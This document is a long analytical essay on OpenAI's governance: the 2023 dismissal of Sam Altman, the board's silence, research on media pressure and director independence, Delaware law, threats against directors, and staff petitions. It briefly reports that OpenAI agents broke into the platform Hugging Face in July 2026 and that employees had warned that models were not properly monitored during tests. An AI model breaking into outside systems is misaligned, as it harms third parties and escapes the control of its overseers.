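Altman had meanwhile set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco. The phrase comes from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation in The New Yorker, which thezvi quotes at length. Altman remembered telling people there to relax, but said his phone records showed him on calls for more than twelve hours a day. Farrow and Marantz reported that his advisers urged an aggressive social media campaign and passed criticism of the board to journalists. Altman has said that he first meant to accept the dismissal and that others drew him back into the fight. thezvi doubts this. Early on Monday,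 Altman did text Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps", though he may have been bargaining.

OpenAI's own managers also contradicted the board. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, sent staff a memo that soon reached the press. It said the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, safety or security practices, and attributed it to a breakdown in communication. This was the most specific explanation anyone at OpenAI had yet given, and it made the directors look as if they had dismissed a chief executive over a misunderstanding.

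Altman's allies gave a more sinister motive, describing the dismissal as a coup by effective altruists. Members of this movement try to work out how to do the most good, and many fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some facts supported the story, and OpenAI's lawyer went through them with Ilya Sutskever in his 2025 deposition, published as *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*. Helen Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement. Holden Karnofsky, also linked to that funder, was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. A month before the dismissal, Toner had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. The directors' brief merger talks with Anthropic must have made the theory more believable.

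The story of an ideological coup fits the evidence badly as an account of why the board acted. Sutskever thought Toner's article "not far from obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported removing her from the board, so he was an unlikely partner in such a plot. Murati, who supplied much of his evidence, testified that her concerns were "completely management related". Emmett Shear, the chief executive the directors hired on Sunday night, said publicly the next day that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. *OpenAI #12*, thezvi's post on a later Wall Street Journal account of the dismissal, calls the coup story entirely false. That goes slightly too far, because several of the directors' complaints were about Altman misreporting safety reviews, and people who worry about AI safety would presumably take those complaints more seriously than most.

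The word "coup" stayed in use after the dispute ended, although the directors had acted within their legal powers. Six months later, a Fortune (2024) article about Toner's side of the story introduced her as one of the "ringleaders" of an "unsuccessful coup" and called the four directors "plotters".

### Why the directors said so little

The directors seem to have avoided making a detailed accusation mainly to protect Murati. thezvi infers this from the Wall Street Journal account by Keach Hagey, who reported that the directors had counted on her support. Altman would have recognised Murati's complaints in any detailed accusation, and she was now running the company.

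The directors also had legal reasons to be careful. Directors who publicly call a named person a liar risk a defamation suit. Truth is a defence in American law, but they would have had to prove it, partly from a memo full of second-hand claims. If they published their lawyers' advice, they could lose the right to keep related advice confidential. Altman was thinking about lawsuits too, and texted Murati that the directors might be "ramped up for crazy lawsuits against me". In May 2026, *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reported that trial witnesses had accused the board of following bad legal advice, while outside experts were more inclined to blame poor governance. Because legal advice is normally secret, it is hard to know whether the lawyers recommended silence or the directors chose it.

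Practical difficulties probably mattered too. From Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's possible return, and publishing a list of his lies would have made an agreement harder to reach. The directors were also part-timers without a press office, and the people who normally spoke for OpenAI worked for executives who wanted Altman back.

These reasons justify withholding Sutskever's memo, but the directors also knew some things first-hand. According to Hagey, Altman had not told them about ChatGPT before its release, or that he personally owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, an arrangement he described as temporary and made for tax reasons. He had also claimed that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner checked and found that it had approved only one. The directors could have published all of this without exposing Murati. Altman's ownership of the fund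 was a matter of record, so he would have had little basis to sue them for mentioning it.

### What the silence cost

Murati was among the first people the board failed to persuade. Hagey reported that the directors did not tell her why they had dismissed Altman when they asked her to replace him. They had explained by early Monday, but for most of the weekend the person best placed to defend the decision had not been given their reasons. Toner testified that Murati would not stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" what it had done, which Toner thought was partly Murati's job. Each side was waiting for the other to speak first. Murati then signed the letter against the directors, who had kept quiet to protect her.

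A fuller statement might not have saved the board. Farrow and Marantz, who read far more of the evidence than the public could have in 2023, wrote that each alleged deception might "in isolation, be greeted with a shrug". A case built from many small incidents is hard to make in a press release. Whatever employees thought about GPT-4's safety reviews, they would still have had a job offer from Microsoft, and their share sale would still have been at risk.

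The directors needed to convince only some people. Each signature on the letter encouraged others, so if a few dozen doubtful employees had waited a day, they might have slowed it considerably. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also had to choose a side without a clear explanation. If the directors had published three checkable facts on Friday, they would have lost little and might have gained time to find a permanent successor.

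Toner gave her first extensive account in May 2024. She and Tasha McCauley also wrote in The Economist that Altman had fostered a "toxic culture of lying", as The Decoder summarised it. By then the two former directors were disputing an official inquiry as individuals. Their successors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers pointed to the WilmerHale review, which OpenAI said covered dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents. After that review, the new board had declared its "full confidence" in Altman.

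### Evidence from ordinary companies

*The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, by Alexander Dyck, Natalya Volchkova and Luigi Zingales (2008), is the best-known study of whether press coverage changes what companies do. They collected about 100 cases from Russia between 1999 and 2002 in which a company had mistreated its outside shareholders, for example by issuing cheap shares to insiders. They counted articles about each case in the British and American press and checked whether the company reversed the abuse. Each additional article raised the probability of a reversal by about five percentage points.

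The worst abuses may attract both more articles and more opposition of other kinds, so coverage could coincide with reversals without causing them. To account for this, Dyck and his colleagues used the shareholdings of the Hermitage fund, which lobbied foreign journalists about abuses at companies whose shares it owned. Its holdings at the start of the period predicted which abuses would get coverage, and the fund had chosen them before it knew which companies would misbehave. When the researchers looked only at the differences in coverage that those holdings predicted, articles still made reversals more likely. Hermitage could also complain to regulators and go to court, however, so some of the effect may come from those efforts. Dyck and his colleagues concluded that coverage worked partly by damaging companies' reputations abroad and partly by forcing Russian regulators to act.

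Hermitage, which was seeking a profit, used roughly the same tactic as Altman's advisers did in November 2023. Both took their grievances to journalists because they knew that people more powerful than themselves would read the coverage.

Jennifer Joe, Henock Louis and Dahlia Robinson (2009), in *Managers' and Investors' Responses to Media Exposure of Board Ineffectiveness*, studied companies that BusinessWeek magazine had listed as having the worst boards in America. These companies tended to take corrective action, and their shareholders gained. After the lists appeared, individual investors sold shares while investment firms bought them, apparently because the firms expected improvements. This is limited evidence that coverage causes change, because BusinessWeek chose the boards partly by asking large investors and governance specialists, so many of the companies were already under pressure.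 Boards that perform this badly are also likely to look better a few years later, even without coverage.

John Core, Wayne Guay and David Larcker (2008) were much more sceptical in *The Power of the Pen and Executive Compensation*. They examined more than 11,000 articles about chief executives' pay from 1994 to 2002 and found little evidence that boards responded to criticism by cutting excess pay or replacing the chief executive. Journalists chose their targets fairly well, since their criticism depended more on how high pay was for the company's size and performance than on how high it was overall. They also favoured sensational stories, writing more negatively about executives who had just cashed in large stock options.

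In *Public Opinion and Executive Compensation*, Camelia Kuhnen and Alexandra Niessen (2012) studied how companies responded to bad press about pay between 1992 and 2008. Companies granted fewer stock options, which journalists criticised most, and raised salaries and other less controversial forms of pay. Total pay did not change. The shift was larger where directors and executives had more reputation to lose, which suggests that boards were responding to the coverage.

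Journalists can also misjudge a board. In *Watchdog or Lapdog?* (2012), Michael Bednar followed large American companies over several years and measured boards' formal independence separately from directors' social ties to the chief executive. Companies received more favourable coverage when their boards became formally more independent, even if the directors remained socially close to the chief executive. Favourable coverage was in turn associated with higher pay for the chief executive and a lower risk of dismissal. A formally independent director who owes the chief executive a favour may therefore improve the company's press without making the board more willing to act.

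Later researchers have mostly found that coverage has some effect. *The Role of the Media in Corporate Governance* (Baixiao Liu and John McConnell, 2013) examines several hundred large takeover bids. When a bid caused the buyer's share price to fall, managers were more likely to abandon it if the press had covered it heavily and negatively. *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter, 2022) examines the loss of coverage. After a local newspaper closed, nearby facilities of listed companies committed 1.1% more violations and incurred 15% more in penalties. Newspapers usually close for reasons unrelated to how nearby facilities behave, so this result is less likely to arise from bad behaviour attracting coverage. However, the study measures wrongdoing by facilities, and board decisions are at most a distant cause of that.

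The findings disagree largely because the researchers measured different things. Anyone can see whether a company has cancelled a share issue or dropped a takeover bid. Pay comes in many forms, so a board can change the one that critics object to without reducing the total. The readers differed too. Russian companies that wanted foreign capital had reason to care about coverage in the Financial Times, and regulators could punish them. A newspaper reader who thinks a chief executive earns too much usually has no vote on the matter. A board is therefore most likely to yield when journalists attack a specific decision that it can reverse and their readers include people who can punish it for refusing, both of which were true of Altman's dismissal.

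### The New Yorker investigation of April 2026

The April 2026 New Yorker article by Farrow and Marantz instead challenged Altman. They had conducted more than 100 interviews and obtained over 200 pages of documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. They drew on Sutskever's memos and on notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reported on the day of publication that some directors had read such documents as proof that Altman "could not be trusted" with his role. Farrow and Marantz acknowledged that neither the memos nor the notes contained a single conclusive piece of evidence.

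Several of the allegations concerned what Altman had kept from his board. Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without a required safety review, and McCauley learned of it from an employee who took her aside after a meeting at which Altman had briefed the directors for hours. Altman had also promised Greg Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if both of them asked him to. The board was alarmed when it later learned of this pact, which in effect gave two of his colleagues the power to dismiss him. All three men confirmed the pact, though Altman disputed how Farrow and Marantz described it and Brockman called it informal.

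The most serious allegation for a board was that OpenAI's minutes misrecorded a director's vote. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm, Karnofsky, then a director, objected that the deal undervalued the nonprofit and voted against it, according to notes made at the time. A lawyer for the board warned that a dissent might prompt someone to investigate the new structure, and the minutes recorded Karnofsky as abstaining, apparently without his consent. OpenAI replied that several employees remembered an abstention and produced the minutes, but these can't settle the matter because their accuracy is in dispute.

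OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that it received between 1% and 2%. Researchers believed that the company was saving its better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. Altman answered many of the personal allegations by saying that he did not remember the event or remembered it differently.

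Four days after the New Yorker article was published, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Altman responded that afternoon with a blog post and a family photograph that he hoped would deter the next attacker, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He called the article "incendiary" and wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", as TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* reported. He also wrote that he was not proud of being conflict averse or of how he had handled himself in the conflict with the earlier board. After that, much of the news was about the attack and his reply, and less was about Karnofsky's vote.

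Some OpenAI board members had told Farrow and Marantz that doubts about the WilmerHale review could create "a need for another investigation", but the board announced none and none has become public. Three weeks after the article appeared, the columnist Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that she saw "little chance of another dramatic termination" and thought the new directors were more concerned with returns for investors. In May, Taylor, the board's chair, defended Altman in court as "transparent". By late August, Altman was still chief executive and Brockman ran daily operations, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Sutskever had written a second critical memo in 2023, about Brockman.

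A shorter, less dramatic story drew a quicker official response. On 16 April The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had put $375 million of his own money. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. On 8 May James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman asking for documents about the committee that OpenAI's board had set up to review conflicts of interest (House Oversight Committee, 2026). His letter relied heavily on the Journal's article and did not cite The New Yorker. Six Republican attorneys general also asked the federal securities regulator to investigate, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. The Decoder also reported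 that Comer had demanded Altman's testimony, but his letter requests only the documents and a briefing from a company legal officer.

Officials could act on the Helion story because it concerned one transaction, with figures, that an existing rule might cover. Taylor said Altman had recused himself from the discussions about Helion, which is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest and leaves the chief executive in place. The New Yorker wrote about Altman's character, and the only effective response would have been to dismiss him. The directors had little reason to do that, because many of the events were years old, the board had already declared its full confidence in him, and no large group of staff or investors was threatening to leave if he stayed. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) ends with the question of whether any of the legal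 issues could change OpenAI's course, though so far none has led to Altman's removal.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a director who would not also sit on the business's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* called the timing closer to a "PR move", because the appointment followed weeks of coverage of OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The coverage may explain why the Foundation chose a safety researcher and announced him when it did, but the Foundation's agreement with California required it to appoint someone by late October.

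## Personal pressure on individual directors

A director who votes against a chief executive may lose friends, be sued, damage their reputation or fear for their safety. The duty of loyalty requires directors to disregard these harms. But boards are small, so one vote can decide the outcome. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 with no votes to spare, and frightening or shaming one director out of their vote could have prevented it.

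### The year Sutskever waited

Ilya Sutskever testified that he had waited at least a year for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When a lawyer asked how long he had been planning Sam Altman's removal, he objected to the word "planning", because until then it "didn't seem feasible". At the 2026 trial, he said he had discussed the idea with Mira Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

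OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023, so a dismissal needed five votes. Three directors had left by the end of July: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. Their departures cut the number of votes needed to four. If the four directors who dismissed Altman in November had tried in January, they would have needed the vote of at least one of these three.

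Altman's friendships protected him because Sutskever expected his friends to defend him and so held back. Nobody knows whether Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd would have done so. Influence of this kind rarely leaves evidence. Sutskever remembered the three leaving for different reasons, and if they had not left within a few months of each other, outsiders might never have learned that a director wanted Altman gone.

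### Why Sutskever changed sides

Three days after Altman's dismissal, Sutskever said publicly that he "deeply regrets" his part in it (Hetzner and Ivanova). In court, he said he backed Altman's return because "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). He also testified to a strong attachment to OpenAI, saying, "I felt like I put my life into it" (WIRED, *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*).

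Others gave a more personal reason for Sutskever's change of mind. The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that Anna Brockman, Greg Brockman's wife, had wept and pleaded with him at the office to reconsider. Sutskever had officiated at the couple's wedding in the same office in 2019. Greg Brockman has said he and Sutskever were "joined at the hip" until the dismissal.

Sutskever's own explanation for his reversal fits his later behaviour better than friendship does. He said that the company's chance of survival had collapsed, not that he had been wrong about Altman. He still confirmed his criticisms of Altman under oath in 2026, whereas someone who had reversed out of friendship would probably have softened them. A lawyer for OpenAI also said he had been estranged from both men ever since. Reuters reported that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first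 about Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's staff, which would explain why he reversed so suddenly.

Friendship may still have affected how Sutskever changed sides. A director who only wanted to save the company could have voted for Altman's return without publicly expressing regret. Sutskever also has reasons to prefer the version in which he rescued OpenAI, including a stake in the company that he valued at about $7 billion in May 2026. But he was an executive who had worked with both men for years, so his case is weak evidence of how independent directors respond to such pressure. The three independent directors on OpenAI's board held out longer than he did.

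### How directors treat a colleague who breaks ranks

In *Keeping Directors in Line* (2003), James Westphal and Poonam Khanna studied social punishment among directors. They surveyed directors and chief executives of large American companies about four changes that executives tend to dislike: dismissing the chief executive, making someone other than the chief executive chairman, setting up an independent committee to nominate directors, and removing a takeover defence. They also asked how directors treated one another, for example whether they left a colleague out of informal meetings or stopped asking for that person's opinion.

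Directors who had taken part in one of the four changes reported more exclusion on their other boards. A director who dismissed a chief executive at one company could therefore find that colleagues at another, unaffected company had stopped consulting them. Directors treated this way were less likely to support such changes afterwards. Westphal and Khanna saw this exclusion as one way executives as a group had resisted pressure from shareholders.

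The survey is good evidence that the punishment existed, but weaker evidence of how strongly it deterred people. Abrasive directors may be both more willing to confront a chief executive and more likely to be left out of dinners, whatever they vote for. The study also describes a business elite that has since changed. Chu and Davis (2016) found that companies in the 2000s stopped favouring directors who already had many board seats, and that the "inner circle" of well-connected directors disappeared. Directors who share fewer boards have fewer chances to shun each other. Chu and Davis also repeated three classic studies of this network and found that the earlier results about its effects no longer held up well.

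Directors of AI companies may be an exception, because many of them belong to a small group of founders, investors and researchers around San Francisco who fund and hire one another. Helen Toner, an academic based partly in Washington, had less to lose in that group than Adam D'Angelo, who ran a technology company in the area. Yet D'Angelo also voted for the dismissal and did not join the staff's letter, so social exposure alone evidently did not decide who held firm.

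### Personal ties in the Delaware courts

Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware judges decide whether a director's friendships matter legally. The stock exchange's independence test mainly covers jobs, payments and family. Delaware judges ask whether a particular director can be impartial about a particular person, usually because someone wants the company to sue one of its own executives or large shareholders.

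The Oracle case of 2003 went furthest in treating personal ties as a threat to directors' independence. Oracle's board had asked two directors, both Stanford professors, to decide whether the company should sue its chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other insiders over alleged insider trading. One of the accused was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the two directors. Another was a major donor to the university, and Ellison had been discussing large gifts to it. Neither director depended on any of the accused for income. Judge Leo Strine nevertheless ruled that they had not shown they were independent, and wrote that "*homo sapiens* is not merely *homo economicus*", meaning that people act out of friendship and loyalty as well as for money.

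A year later, in a case about Martha Stewart's media company, the Delaware Supreme Court held that friendship and moving in the same social circle were not enough to cast doubt on a director's independence. The two rulings differ partly because Oracle's committee had to show that it was independent, whereas the shareholder suing Stewart had to give reasons for thinking that the directors were not.

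Shareholders have since met that burden with more specific facts. In Sandys v. Pincus (2016), insiders at the games company Zynga, including its founder Mark Pincus, had sold shares for about $236 million shortly before the price fell. One director and her husband co-owned a private plane with Pincus. The Supreme Court reasoned that people rarely share a plane unless they are very close, and let the shareholder's case proceed.

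Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) shows how gratitude can compromise a director's independence. Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. One director owed his whole career at the company to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign to name a college building after the director. A lower court considered him independent because he had once voted against letting the chief executive also serve as chairman. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because someone can oppose a benefactor on a question of governance and still be unable to sue him.

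In both later cases, the judges found only that there was reason to doubt a director's independence, not that the director had acted wrongly. None of these rulings bars a friend of the chief executive from voting on whether to dismiss him. If Sutskever had proposed the removal in January 2023, any director close to Altman could lawfully have voted against it, as long as they honestly believed keeping him was best for the mission.

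### What Delaware changed in 2025

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 21, which made it harder to challenge deals between a company and its own directors, officers or controlling shareholders. Some companies had been leaving the state, or threatening to, because they thought its judges had become too strict. The statute created "safe harbours", procedures that protect a deal from legal challenge. Most deals with a controlling shareholder are protected if either an informed committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders approves them. A deal that takes the company private needs both approvals.

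SB 21 also changed how judges assess friendship. At a company with listed shares, a judge must now presume that a director is disinterested if the board has found that they meet the stock exchange's test for independence from the company and, where one is involved, from the controlling shareholder. A shareholder can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. A jointly owned plane might still be enough, but shared universities and charitable gifts, as in Oracle, probably would not be. The statute also limits most shareholders who inspect company records before suing to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which seldom mention directors' friendships.

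The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the statute on 27 February 2026 in Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group, rejecting a claim by a shareholder challenging a deal that the statute violated the state's constitution. *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, explains that the court also upheld the provision applying the new rules to earlier deals. Directors and controlling shareholders who follow the procedures are now safe from damages and from court orders undoing the deal, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues, 2026). Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) welcomed the greater certainty for companies planning such deals. The court ruled on the legislature's powers, so it did not settle how close a friendship must be to overcome the presumption.

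Under SB 21, a board's own finding that a director is independent carries more weight in court at a listed company such as Alphabet. The presumption of independence does not cover the OpenAI Foundation, because a nonprofit has no listed shares. The law has probably reduced the legal risk of approving a deal for a friend, but it does not help a director who wants to refuse one.

### The lawyer's warning to Toner

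During the November 2023 crisis, a lawyer for OpenAI told Toner that the company might collapse because of Altman's dismissal and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately, according to Robison (2023) in *One of the two female OpenAI board members*. Toner called the warning an "intimidation tactic". This is only her account, and the lawyer, whom she did not name, may remember giving more cautious advice.

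The warning would have been weak even at an ordinary company. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts leave a decision alone if directors made it in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest. Directors who dismiss a chief executive under those conditions have not breached their duty, even if the company then fails.

The threat of a lawsuit was weaker still at OpenAI. The board governed a Delaware nonprofit with charitable status, as Foley & Lardner (2024) point out, so Toner owed her loyalty to its mission and not to investors. She was entitled to ask whether the survival of the business served that mission. The subsidiary's investors had little basis for a claim, since its agreement with them gave the mission priority over profit and advised them to think of their investment as something like a donation. Reuters reported during the crisis that some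 were exploring a lawsuit against the board anyway, but they never brought one. State attorneys general are the officials best placed to sue a charity's directors, and they were unlikely to penalise a director for refusing to resign at the request of staff and investors.

Courts are also much more likely to fault directors for resigning hastily than to require them to resign. In 2013 Strine refused to dismiss a case against the independent directors of Puda Coal, who had quit after learning that the chairman had apparently taken the company's main business for himself. He suggested that leaving the company under the chairman's control might itself have been a breach of duty. If all four of OpenAI's remaining directors had followed the lawyer's advice at once, the charity would have had no board and nobody to appoint a new one.

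The lawyer could have made a better argument. OpenAI's nonprofit held one very valuable asset, its control of the business, and directors who risked it without proper thought could have breached their duty of care. Sutskever's testimony gives this criticism some support. According to WIRED, he called the process rushed and said the board had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". But directors who realise they have rushed a decision should reconsider it, which they can't do after resigning.

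A weak legal threat can still work on a director who has nobody to help assess it. The lawyer who warned Toner represented OpenAI, whose executives wanted Altman back, so she needed advice from someone else. She had to judge the warning within days, while nearly all the staff were threatening to quit. She eventually gave up her seat in a negotiated settlement, which suggests that the prospect of losing the staff mattered more than the warning did.

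### Who pays when someone sues a director

Most directors have three layers of protection against paying damages themselves. A Delaware corporation, including a nonprofit, can state in its charter that directors will not owe it damages for carelessness. Such a provision does not cover disloyalty or bad faith.

The company can also indemnify its directors, which means paying their legal bills and, in many cases, what they owe after a settlement or judgment. To qualify, a director must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the decision served the company. If the company sues a director, or a shareholder does so on its behalf, the company can normally pay the director's legal costs but not the damages. Companies often pay legal costs during a case, on condition that the director repays the money if a court later finds that they didn't qualify.

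This support can continue after a director leaves. In a deposition almost two years after the crisis, and more than a year after he had left to found a competitor, Sutskever testified that he had received no legal bills and that OpenAI was probably paying them. Directors who lose a dispute might worry that their successors will stop covering their legal costs. Delaware law reduces that risk, because a company generally cannot cancel an indemnity in its charter or bylaws after the events behind a claim have occurred.

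Directors' and officers' insurance reimburses the company for what it pays on a director's behalf, and many policies also pay the director directly if the company is bankrupt or refuses to help. Insurers typically exclude proven fraud and illegal profits. Many also exclude lawsuits by the company against its own directors, which dismissed directors might fear from the people who replaced them.

Directors very rarely pay damages or legal costs out of their own pockets. *Outside Director Liability*, by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner (2006), found 13 cases in the 25 years since 1980 in which outside directors of American public companies had done so. These included Enron and WorldCom, two of the largest corporate frauds in American history. The count leaves out private companies and charities, but it suggests that directors should fear the lawsuit itself more than its financial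 result. Indemnities and insurance don't give a director back the months spent on depositions or stop opposing lawyers from reading their messages aloud in court.

### Reputation and the departure of Larry Summers

Larry Summers lost his seat on OpenAI's board over matters unrelated to the company. Summers, a former US treasury secretary and president of Harvard, had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. In November 2025, members of Congress released his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender. The following Monday, Summers said he was "deeply ashamed" of the relationship and would withdraw from public roles. He resigned from the board two days later (Hutchinson, 2025, *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations*).

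Summers described his resignation as "in line with my announcement to step away from my public commitments" (Stieber, 2025, *Summers resigns from OpenAI board following release of Epstein emails*). OpenAI said that he had decided to resign and that "we respect his decision" (Fortune, 2025). His colleagues may have privately urged him to go, but his resignation can be explained without that. He was giving up several other positions in the same week, so he would probably have left OpenAI's board whatever the other directors thought.

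Summers's departure shows how quickly damage to a director's reputation can force him off a board, but it does not show that such damage can change how a director votes. No decision at OpenAI depended on his leaving, and nobody had demanded a particular decision in exchange for leaving him alone. His departure did make it harder for outsiders to understand the earlier crisis. He and Bret Taylor had overseen the WilmerHale investigation of Altman's dismissal, and after November 2025 only Taylor was still on the board to answer questions about it.

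The attacks on Toner's reputation in 2023 were directly connected to a board decision. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have set back the benefits of AI for the world, as Robison reported. Such criticism may well have ended her chances of joining another technology company's board. It did her much less harm among people who study AI policy, and she later became interim head of the research centre where she worked. A director whose career lies outside the industry is less harmed by the industry's disapproval.

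Research on companies outside AI suggests that directors have reason to care about their reputations, though this concern does not always make them more obedient. *Financial Fraud, Director Reputation, and Shareholder Wealth* (Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani, 2007) found that outside directors of companies accused of fraud in shareholder lawsuits were no more likely than usual to leave those boards, but they lost seats on other boards, and lost more when the alleged fraud was more serious. A director who expects a scandal therefore has a selfish reason to confront the chief executive early.

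In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (2016), Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao studied listed companies in China, which must disclose how individual directors vote. Directors with more of their careers ahead of them were more likely to vote against management, and dissenters later received more outside opportunities. These results seem to contradict Westphal and Khanna, but the difference may lie in who knew about the dissent. Investors and regulators in China could see who had dissented and value them for it. American boards usually keep votes secret, so the people most likely to know who opposed the chief executive are other directors and executives, who may resent it. Publishing votes might therefore make independent directors at AI companies more willing to dissent, although it would also let a founder angry about a decision see which directors to blame.

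### Threats and violence

Threats against AI companies have so far mainly targeted executives and staff. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after police received a report that a man had threatened to harm people there. The company told employees to hide their badges and avoid wearing its logo. The man had earlier been associated with Stop AI, a protest group that says it is committed to non-violence. The attacks on Altman's home happened in April 2026 and included the Molotov cocktail thrown days after The New Yorker published its investigation of him.

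No public evidence links either event to a decision by OpenAI's board. The attackers could not negotiate over one, and Altman kept his job. If anything, the violence in April probably helped him by drawing attention away from the allegations. A board would also have good reason to avoid appearing to give in, since a concession would encourage others to try the same thing.

A longer campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested products on animals, suggests that intimidation works better on a company's business partners than on its directors. Animal-rights activists began trying to close Huntingdon in 1999. Masked men beat its managing director outside his home in 2001. Activists also harassed the staff of its bank, its insurance broker and firms that traded its shares, and several of these firms stopped doing business with it. In 2005 the New York Stock Exchange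 postponed its parent company's listing at the last moment. Huntingdon's own board kept testing on animals throughout. The bank and the broker could stop being targets by giving up one small client, while Huntingdon's directors would have had to give up the company's entire business.

An outside director of an AI company is in some ways closer to the bank's position, because the job is part-time and the director can resign. Companies routinely pay for their chief executives' security but seldom for that of part-time directors. If threats spread to boards, the first effect would probably be that a director quietly resigns or a good candidate declines a seat. The minutes would not record either as a decision made under pressure.

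## Staff petitions, leaks and resignations

AI company employees rarely threaten to quit together, as most of OpenAI's staff did in 2023. People who object to a decision usually begin by asking about it in a company chat channel or at a staff meeting. If that fails, they may sign a petition, give documents to a journalist, or resign and explain why in public. These actions don't stop the company from operating, so they change decisions mainly by informing or embarrassing people.

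### Why complaints reach executives first

Executives make most of the decisions that staff complain about and can usually reverse them without asking the board. An engineer may talk to managers every day but never meet a director. Directors hear of most complaints from the managers involved, who have an incentive to settle the matter quietly or call it minor.

Months before OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to members of Congress, who were relying on The New York Times. It is unclear whether any director heard the warnings before the break-in. If none did, the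 board's power to halt a release was of no use, because the only people who knew of the problem were under pressure to ship.

Some staff have asked for a way to raise concerns without going through their managers. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter calling for an anonymous process for raising concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation.

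Leaks can work faster than petitions because they reach people the company cannot discipline. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Sam Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and within about a week OpenAI was releasing former staff from these promises. Few people would defend the practice in public, and executives did not need a board vote to end it.

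The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that those who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which leaves those who stay without the members who would have complained loudest. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic. OpenAI's board announced its Safety and Security Committee eleven days after his public criticism. Leike's departure may have hastened that decision, but OpenAI had also just begun training a new model, which would have been reason enough by itself.

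### Google's pledge against weapons work

In early 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the US defence department with Project Maven, a programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them eventually signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. Bloomberg later reported that a group of engineers had also refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win sensitive government work.

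Roughly one in twenty of Alphabet's employees, who numbered about 85,000 at the time, signed. That was enough to persuade Google not to renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff of the decision in June. A week later Pichai published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Greene also sat on Alphabet's board, but she announced the decision as a manager, and it is unclear whether the other directors discussed it.

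Google gave up little money by conceding. It told staff the contract was worth about $9 million, less than a hundredth of one percent of Alphabet's revenue that year, although internal emails showed that some managers hoped it would bring in much more later. The pledge was also narrower than the one staff had asked for, since Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The pledge still had some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a defence cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

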